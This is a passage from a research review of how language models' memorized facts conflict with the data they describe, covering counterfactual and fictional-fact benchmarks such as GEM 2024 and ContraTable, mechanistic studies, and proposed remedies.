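- *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested three models on competition problems. All three did better on problems from before their cutoff, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the latest cutoff, had the largest advantage (1.01 points out of 7, against 0.44 for o3 and 0.40 for DeepSeek-R1). That ranking is what memory would produce. But only 20% of the problems were new to Gemini, and for some competitions the advantage disappeared or reversed, so the newest problems may simply have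 been harder.
- Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of models from the same family with different cutoffs, but compared each model's scores before and after its own cutoff instead of comparing the two models on the same months. They suspect that recent papers may have produced easier questions, which could have hidden a benefit from memory. Their monthly scores could probably settle this.

FreshTab would make such a study fairly easy, since its monthly sets now fall before some models' cutoffs and after others'. The study would mainly need to be large, because the calculation involves four scores, each with its own random error. With 500 statements per score, the margin of error would be nearly 7 points. About 2,500 statements per score would reduce it to 3 points, or somewhat more if errors cluster in certain tables. That would take 500 tables with five statements each, and the English search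 alone found 531 pages in four months. The old and new tables should also have the same mix of prescribed kinds, and the scoring should use a judge that agrees well with people.

So far, researchers have mostly cited FreshTab for its findings on metrics. Eida and colleagues cite the disagreement between its automatic and human scores to explain why they check statements by running code. They used invented tables rather than new ones, so later models can't learn the facts from other sources. That may happen with the Quintd records, which *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* reuses. Kochelka and colleagues also used invented facts, alongside real and altered ones, which makes it possible to compare cases where a model has no memory of the facts with cases where its memory conflicts with the data.

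## Experiments with altered and invented facts

To find out whether memory interferes with reading, experimenters keep the structure of the data and change the facts, so that reading and recalling give different answers. Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, introduced the version of this design that other data-to-text researchers have since adopted. They used short lists of facts instead of tables, and made three versions of each list. The examples below come from GEM 2024, a competition that reused the design:

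| Version | Record | Answer from reading | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Barack Obama, birth year 1961 | 1961 | 1961 |
| Counterfactual | Lady Gaga, birth year 1961 | 1961 | 1986 |
| Fictional | Wonyer Lator, birth year 4397 | 4397 | none |

If a system does worse on the fictional version than on the factual one, familiar facts were helping it. If it does worse still on the counterfactual version, the extra loss comes from memorized facts that conflict with the table. The two effects aren't perfectly separated, because invented names cause other difficulties. Nothing in the name "Oscasala", for instance, indicates whether it belongs to a city or a company, which affects how the sentence should be worded.

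### A first test with GPT-3.5

Axelsson and Skantze drew 70 sets of seven connected facts from Wikidata, each centred on a person. For the counterfactual version, a program replaced every entity with a random one of the same class, such as one city with another. It also kept dates in their original order to reduce the number of people recorded as dying before they were born, though one altered record still has a person born in 1975 taking part in a sporting event in 1970. GPT-3 invented the entities for the fictional version, and GPT-3.5 then described all 210 sets.

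Crowdworkers hardly agreed on which facts the texts expressed, so Axelsson and Skantze checked the texts themselves:

| Version | Facts stated | Facts left out | Facts contradicted | Texts with added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 | 2 | 17 | 12 of 70 |
| Counterfactual | 470 | 8 | 12 | 10 of 70 |
| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 | 9 of 70 |

The factual version has the most contradictions, whereas the counterfactual version should have the most if GPT-3.5 had often replaced altered facts with real ones. The total number of facts left out or contradicted is almost the same in all three versions (19, 20 and 22 out of 490), but the kind of error differs. GPT-3.5 tended to misstate real facts and leave out invented ones, and that difference is statistically significant. None of the comparisons with the counterfactual version is statistically significant.

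Additions were about equally common in all three versions. One recurring addition was that the person was "survived by" a spouse, child or parent. This also appeared for invented people, so it probably comes from the usual wording of obituaries rather than from anything the model had learned about the person.

### GEM 2024

*The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization* (Mille, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to two sources: the 2020 WebNLG test set, which had been online for more than three years, and newly collected Wikidata facts about people. Each source had three versions, making six test sets. The inputs had between two and seven facts. One factual input gives the birth date and occupation of Nie Haisheng, a fighter pilot, and its counterfactual version is about the Roman poet Martial.

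The human ratings came out a year later in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025). At least two people rated each system's texts for 180 inputs from every set. They scored each text from 1 to 7 on whether it included all of the information in the input, and separately on whether it included nothing else. Raters were told that real-world truth didn't matter.

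The next table gives the scores for "nothing else", averaged over the two sources, where higher is better:

| System | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional | Gap, counterfactual | Gap, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST (Mixtral, with examples in the prompt) | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 | −0.55 | −0.12 |
| DipInfo-UniTo (Mistral 7B) | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 | −0.28 | −0.39 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN (Mistral 7B) | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 | −0.43 | −0.20 |
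| RDFpyrealb (rules only) | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| OSU CompLing (Llama 2 7B) | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 | −0.42 | −0.63 |
| DCU-NLG-Small (rules, then a small T5 model) | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 | −0.57 | −0.39 |
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB (T5 and GPT-4), WebNLG only | 5.82 | 5.29 | 5.73 | −0.53 | −0.09 |

The scores for omissions show the same pattern, with smaller gaps for most systems:

| System | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional | Gap, counterfactual | Gap, fictional |
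|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.95 | −0.27 | −0.04 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.63 | 5.58 | 5.55 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.48 | 5.33 | 5.48 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.60 | 5.57 | 5.54 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| OSU CompLing | 4.99 | 4.74 | 4.47 | −0.25 | −0.52 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.66 | 4.36 | 4.38 | −0.30 | −0.28 |
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB, WebNLG only | 5.42 | 5.21 | 5.35 | −0.21 | −0.07 |

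RDFpyrealb is the most useful system here because it has no learned knowledge of the world and uses hand-written rules to turn each fact into a clause, whatever the names are. If raters simply disliked false or silly statements, its scores should have fallen along with those of the other systems, but they hardly changed. Over all three versions, it ranked third of six for avoiding omissions, practically level with second place, and fourth for avoiding additions. On the counterfactual sets, it shared the top group for avoiding omissions. It came last for grammar and fluency.

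All six systems that include a language model lost points for additions on the counterfactual sets, but conflict with memorized facts doesn't fully explain the losses. Four of the six did worst on the counterfactual data, as expected if such conflict caused the errors, while DipInfo-UniTo and OSU CompLing did worst on the fictional data. The five systems that entered both halves of the competition lost an average of 0.45 points on counterfactual data and 0.35 on fictional data, so only the 0.10 difference looks like harm from conflict. DCU-NLG-Small had the largest counterfactual loss, although its only neural component is a model with 0.2 billion parameters that rewrites the output of a rule-based system. A model that small can't have learned many facts, so some of its loss probably comes from garbling odd combinations of names.

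The Spanish results point more clearly to conflict. All three systems with Spanish output scored lower for additions on counterfactual data than on fictional data, by 0.19 to 0.34 points. OSU CompLing lost 0.63 points on fictional data in English but none in Spanish.

All of these gaps are small on a seven-point scale. Sedoc and colleagues tested the differences between systems for significance, but not the differences between versions. If scores for single texts have a standard deviation of around 1.5 points, a gap below about 0.2 could easily be due to chance. The raters may also have let style affect their judgment. They gave DCU-NLG-PBN's grammar 6.06 on factual data and 5.67 on counterfactual data, though false facts should not make a model's grammar worse. On the factual WebNLG set, they rated the original human-written texts lower for additions than the output of five of the seven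 systems.

Four LLM judges rated the same texts and gave every system higher scores than people did, usually between 6.5 and 7. For the same five systems, the judges' scores for additions fell by an average of 0.15 points on counterfactual data and only 0.02 on fictional data. *Task Matters* (2025) found that memory conflicts could be particularly harmful when a model evaluates text. The judges' average for RDFpyrealb fell by only 0.05, so there is little sign of that effect here.

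### ContraTable

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested larger and more complicated data than the short GEM inputs. Their benchmark, ContraTable, uses a real football database with linked tables of players, clubs, countries, games and transfers. In an altered copy, they swapped facts that a model is likely to have learned, such as the capitals of countries, the stadiums of clubs and the citizenship of players, and shifted heights and birth dates slightly. They changed related facts together, such as a country's name and its code, and left the transfers and game events unchanged.

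A program worked out the correct answers separately for each copy, unlike in GLEAN, where altered questions kept the original answers. There are 214 matched pairs of questions at three levels:

- Level 1 (61 pairs): read one row of one table, for example to find a country's capital.
- Level 2 (79 pairs): follow a link between tables, for example from a player to a country.
- Level 3 (74 pairs): first work out which rows matter, by sorting transfers by date, counting or comparing.

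The prompt contained a sample of rows that always included the necessary ones, along with an instruction to use only the tables. It gave no hint that anything was false. The table shows accuracy on the original and then on the altered data, with the difference in brackets:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4%, 100% (+1.6) | 94.9%, 88.6% (−6.3) | 94.6%, 89.2% (−5.4) |
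| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100%, 100% (0) | 94.9%, 84.8% (−10.1) | 77.0%, 58.1% (−18.9) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4%, 96.7% (−1.6) | 89.9%, 69.6% (−20.3) | 66.2%, 55.4% (−10.8) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 96.7%, 98.4% (+1.6) | 92.4%, 72.2% (−20.3) | 59.5%, 44.6% (−14.9) |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 91.8%, 86.9% (−4.9) | 74.7%, 43.0% (−31.6) | 45.9%, 33.8% (−12.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5%, 68.9% (−19.7) | 78.5%, 35.4% (−43.0) | 40.5%, 31.1% (−9.5) |
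| Qwen3.5-2B | 80.3%, 65.6% (−14.8) | 63.3%, 34.2% (−29.1) | 43.2%, 35.1% (−8.1) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 73.8%, 57.4% (−16.4) | 30.4%, 16.5% (−13.9) | 29.7%, 28.4% (−1.4) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 45.9%, 34.4% (−11.5) | 10.1%, 7.6% (−2.5) | 28.4%, 23.0% (−5.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without instruction training | 18.0%, 1.6% (−16.4) | 0%, 1.3% (+1.3) | 0%, 0% (0) |

The strongest models read single cells almost perfectly, even when the values were false. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older model, lost 20 points on the same lookups.

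Wang and Liu conclude that the gap grows as the reasoning gets harder. For the better models it does grow from Level 1 to Level 2, but only one of the ten models, GPT-5.4-Mini, has its largest gap at Level 3. The gap peaks at Level 2 for six of the others and at Level 1 for the three weakest. One likely reason is that many Level 3 questions depend on transfers, which Wang and Liu left unchanged, so the altered cells affect fewer of the answers. Weak models also have few correct answers to lose at that level.

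These percentages are based on small numbers of questions. GPT-5.4-Mini's 19-point drop at Level 3 was from 57 correct answers to 43. Gemini's 5-point drop was from 70 to 66, and a difference of four questions could be due to chance even if no answer changed from wrong to right.

Each model had to give a short explanation with its answer, and GPT-4o graded the two together. Wang and Liu revised the grading prompt until GPT-4o's judgments passed a manual check, but they don't report how often it still made mistakes.

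### Overriding the table or filling a gap

Wang and Liu read the explanations behind answers that changed and found that many appealed to real-world knowledge. They didn't count these explanations or test the models without the tables. They also didn't count how many wrong answers matched the original facts, which would at least distinguish recall from ordinary misreading.

Even with those counts, there would be two ways for memory to produce the gap. A model may find the right cell and answer from memory anyway. Or it may fail to find the cell and use memory to fill the hole. Let *r* be the chance that it reads the table correctly, *f* the chance that memory supplies the real-world answer when reading fails, and *o* the chance that memory overrides a correct reading. Then

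accuracy on original data = *r* + (1 − *r*)*f*

accuracy on altered data = *r*(1 − *o*)

Overriding the table with memory doesn't lower accuracy on the original data, because both give the same answer. GPT-5.4-Mini's Level 3 scores are consistent with either of two extremes. If it never overrides the table, it reads correctly 58% of the time and, on the original data, answers 45% of the rest correctly from memory. If it never fills gaps from memory, it reads correctly 77% of the time and overrides a quarter of those readings.

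A model that overrides the table with memorized facts has to learn to follow the table. If it uses those facts only to fill in what it fails to read, it has to get better at reading tables, and its score on the original data overstated that ability.

A third copy of the database, with invented countries, clubs and players, would show whether GPT-5.4-Mini had been using memory to fill gaps or to override the table. The model could not have memorized facts about invented entities, so its accuracy would equal *r*, which is about 58% if it had been filling gaps and about 77% if it had been overriding the table. ContraTable has no such copy, but GEM 2024 includes a fictional version. On average, its human scores on fictional data are closer to the counterfactual scores than to the factual ones, which suggests that losing the help of memory matters more than overriding does. The LLM judges' scores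 suggest the opposite.

ContraTable's questions also require a model to follow particular links, whereas a model writing a description can choose easier facts. The near-perfect lookup results at Level 1 are probably a better guide to accuracy in simple sentences about one table, and the results at the other two levels to accuracy in more complex sentences.

### How memory competes with the prompt

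A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, for instance from a table cell to the sentence that the model is writing. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time and seems to hold much of what the model learned in training. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, describe it as a kind of lookup. If *x* is the model's internal representation of the current position, the output is

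FFN(*x*) = Σ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, with *a*ⱼ = σ(*k*ⱼ · *x*)

Each *k*ⱼ is a pattern, and the function σ turns the match between *x* and that pattern into a strength *a*ⱼ. The better the match, the more of the stored content *v*ⱼ the layer adds. When a model describes the altered record of the Battle of White Mountain from Kochelka and colleagues' study, attention can copy "2013" from the input, while feed-forward layers that match the name of the battle make "1620" more likely. Roughly speaking, the model writes whichever year has the stronger signal.

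Huang and colleagues measured what share of these patterns was active in each layer of Llama 3 8B. The share was higher for answers that contradicted a given passage than for answers that agreed with it, mainly in the middle-to-late layers. They labelled the answers by asking the model without the passage, so some of the extra activity may reflect wrong recall rather than the model using its memory instead of the passage.

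They got better evidence by switching off eight selected feed-forward layers, multiplying each layer's output by zero. This made the model less likely to give answers that contradict the passage. Switching off randomly chosen layers, early layers or the attention parts worked less well. When they switched off ten or more layers, the model also became much worse at using the passage, so these layers do more than store facts.

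*Task Matters* describes earlier work that found some attention units specialise in memory and others in the prompt. It also describes methods that switch off or adjust the units that cause conflicts.

A model can also hold two conflicting facts at once. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied questions about who holds an office. In some cases four open models named a former office-holder even though other prompts could draw out the newer name. Putting a date in front of the question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases. Replacing the internal state of a single late layer changed the answer in 72% to 85%. So a model that "remembers" an outdated fact hasn't necessarily missed the update. (These are laboratory results for cases that the researchers had already identified. Their automatic detector for new cases did little better than chance.)

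All of these experiments used short-answer questions and mostly small open models. Nobody seems to have repeated them with a model describing a table.

### What prompts, examples and training change

Huang and colleagues also compared several remedies on the same Llama model. They used two kinds of conflict. The natural ones come from six ordinary question sets, where the model's own answer was wrong and the passage was right. The artificial ones come from a benchmark called ConFiQA, in which the passage contains a false fact. The columns show how often the model's answer matched the passage and how often it matched its memory:

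| Method | Natural: passage | Natural: memory | Artificial: passage | Artificial: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 10.9% | 26.2% | 38.5% |
| Special prompt | 55.6% | 7.9% | 66.2% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8% | 6.8% | 78.0% | 5.0% |
| ParamMute | 69.5% | 6.2% | 81.2% | 3.7% |

(The natural columns are averages over the six sets, and the artificial ones cover ConFiQA's simplest questions.)

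The special prompt presents the passage as somebody's opinion and adds an instruction to follow it. It helped a great deal on false passages. It reduced answers from memory on natural conflicts, but reduced correct answers even more. It did little when the artificial questions required several steps, raising matches with the passage only from 14.9% to 16.8%. Fine-tuning raised that figure to 61.4%.

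ParamMute combines switching off layers with extra training that rewards answers based on the passage. On the natural conflicts, each method alone does nearly as well as the two together. With only the layers switched off, 68.6% of answers came from the passage and 6.3% from memory. With only the training, the figures were 69.5% and 7.0%. Training is probably the simpler choice for most developers.

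Training on altered facts does not guarantee accuracy, however. OSU CompLing trained its Llama 2 model on examples that GPT-4 wrote for all three versions of the GEM data, but the model's score for additions still fell by 0.42 points on counterfactual inputs and 0.63 on fictional ones. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* by Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples hardly helped when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned.

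Yamin and colleagues used a harder task, in which the model has to combine the prompt with its memory. In one prompt, they stated that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, then asked whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The model has to accept the false premise but still use its real knowledge of cacti. When the premise agreed with real knowledge, GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered at least 90% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. When it contradicted that knowledge, both scored close to 50%, which is what guessing would give.

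A model describing a table can also mix facts from the table with facts from memory. It might correctly copy the false year 2013 from the table and then add from memory that the Battle of White Mountain was part of the Thirty Years' War, which ended in 1648. Telling the model to ignore all memory wouldn't fully solve this, because it needs general knowledge to understand column names and units.

Another option is to put examples in the prompt. SaarLST, the system with the best average human scores at GEM 2024, searches the WebNLG training data for inputs with the same kinds of facts and shows the model how people described them. In *Team SaarLST at the GEM'24 D2T Task*, Jobanputra and Demberg suggest that this helps the model put the input ahead of its own knowledge. Their system scored well on counterfactual data, but its score for additions had the second-largest drop of any system there,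 and DipInfo-UniTo overtook it. The examples seem to have improved its descriptions in general without making it especially resistant to conflicts between the input and the model's knowledge.

Retrieving a value with code avoids the conflict between the table and what the model learned in training. A database query over ContraTable's altered copy returns the altered capital because the real one is not in that copy. But a language model can still write a wrong query. Wang and Liu plan to compare queries with having the model read the table directly.

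### Facts that have really changed

A table can also conflict with what a model learned in training because the facts changed after the model's cutoff, for example when somebody breaks a record or takes office. The table is then right and the model's memory is outdated. No published experiment on table descriptions seems to use real updates of this kind, so the evidence comes from studies in which models answer questions about short texts.

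Disagreement between a model's memory and a real document is common. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) asked models questions without the relevant document, then compared their answers with it. Mistral 7B's answers conflicted with the document on 27% of the questions in a trivia collection and 80% of those in a news collection. In most of these cases, the model had presumably never learned the answer and guessed wrongly.

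That helps to explain why Huang and colleagues' results differ so much between natural and artificial conflicts. Without any remedy, Llama followed its memory in 11% of the natural conflicts and 39% of the artificial ones. In the natural cases its memory was wrong, and a wrong memory about an obscure matter is likely to be weak. ConFiQA contradicts facts that may have appeared thousands of times in the model's training data. Huang and colleagues argue that artificial conflicts do not reflect the inconsistencies that occur in real use, and based on these figures, a test with altered facts would greatly overstate the problem for an ordinary user.

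An update to a well-known fact is an intermediate case, because the old memory was correct and may be strong. *TASK Memory* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B new facts as text in the prompt and asked about them in different words. Where the model had stored the old fact, it gave that fact in 9.3% of its answers. It gave the new fact about as often whether or not it had stored the old one. A more frequent error was giving the new fact as the answer to a related question about something else, which happened in 24.3% of the related questions that the model could answer correctly on its own. Adjusting the model's internal activity directly, as well as providing the text, reduced the two error rates to 0.5% and 4.8%.

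Real updates also tend to change many facts together. *ViAdminShift* (2026) uses Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform to test whether a model that has learned of the reform also gets the resulting facts about individual wards right. Each of its conflicting passages was true on its stated date, which isn't the case in most older test sets. New results can also change several facts in a table. If Brackwater wins the Lowland Cup twice more, it overtakes Aldermouth, and the total number of titles rises from eleven to thirteen. A program that replaces one cell with a random value may leave the rest of the table inconsistent with it.

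According to the summary in *ViAdminShift*, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) found that language models readily accept coherent evidence that contradicts their memory, but often side with memory when the prompt contains evidence for both answers. A table with a single altered cell may therefore produce more errors than one whose cells are all consistent.

Wikipedia keeps every past version of its pages, so a test with real updates would be fairly simple to build. Researchers could take a table that changed after a model's cutoff, have the model describe the old and new versions, and compare only the statements that depend on the changed cells. Both versions were true when written. FreshTab's search skips pages whose tables were updated in this way.

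### When a model has reason to doubt the table

A careful human writer who received a record dating the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 would suspect a misprint, and a model could reasonably do the same. In real data, an impossible value is usually a mistake, and readers of a news report are better off with the correct date, 1620. Some altered records are impossible rather than just surprising, such as the one with a competitor who hadn't yet been born. Altered facts can also do harm if they circulate. Axelsson and Skantze had to generate their data again after finding statements that readers could have taken for Holocaust denial.

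This is a good argument for raising the doubt, but not for silently changing the value. A model could write that the table gives 2013 but the battle took place in 1620, and the reader would know both dates. If it writes only 1620, the reader can't tell that the table contains something else, and nobody will correct the table. Most tests also include an explicit instruction to use only the data. Wang and Liu point out that tables may differ from public knowledge for good reasons, for example because they are private, more recent or part of a what-if calculation.

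The tests could be fairer to systems that flag doubtful data, though. GEM's raters had to lower the score for any information that wasn't in the input, so a note about a suspicious date would count against a system just as an invented fact would. ContraTable marks each answer only as right or wrong. The tests would be more informative if they recorded whether a model repeats the altered value, repeats it with a warning, leaves it out or replaces it.

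Varying how believable the false values are would also help. A footballer's height that is a few centimetres off is plausible, unlike a capital city on the wrong continent. If models mostly replace the absurd values, they are probably reacting to the implausibility. If they replace the believable ones just as often, memory is a better explanation. ContraTable contains both kinds of alteration, and Wang and Liu have published their data, so anyone could begin by sorting the existing answers by the type of fact changed.
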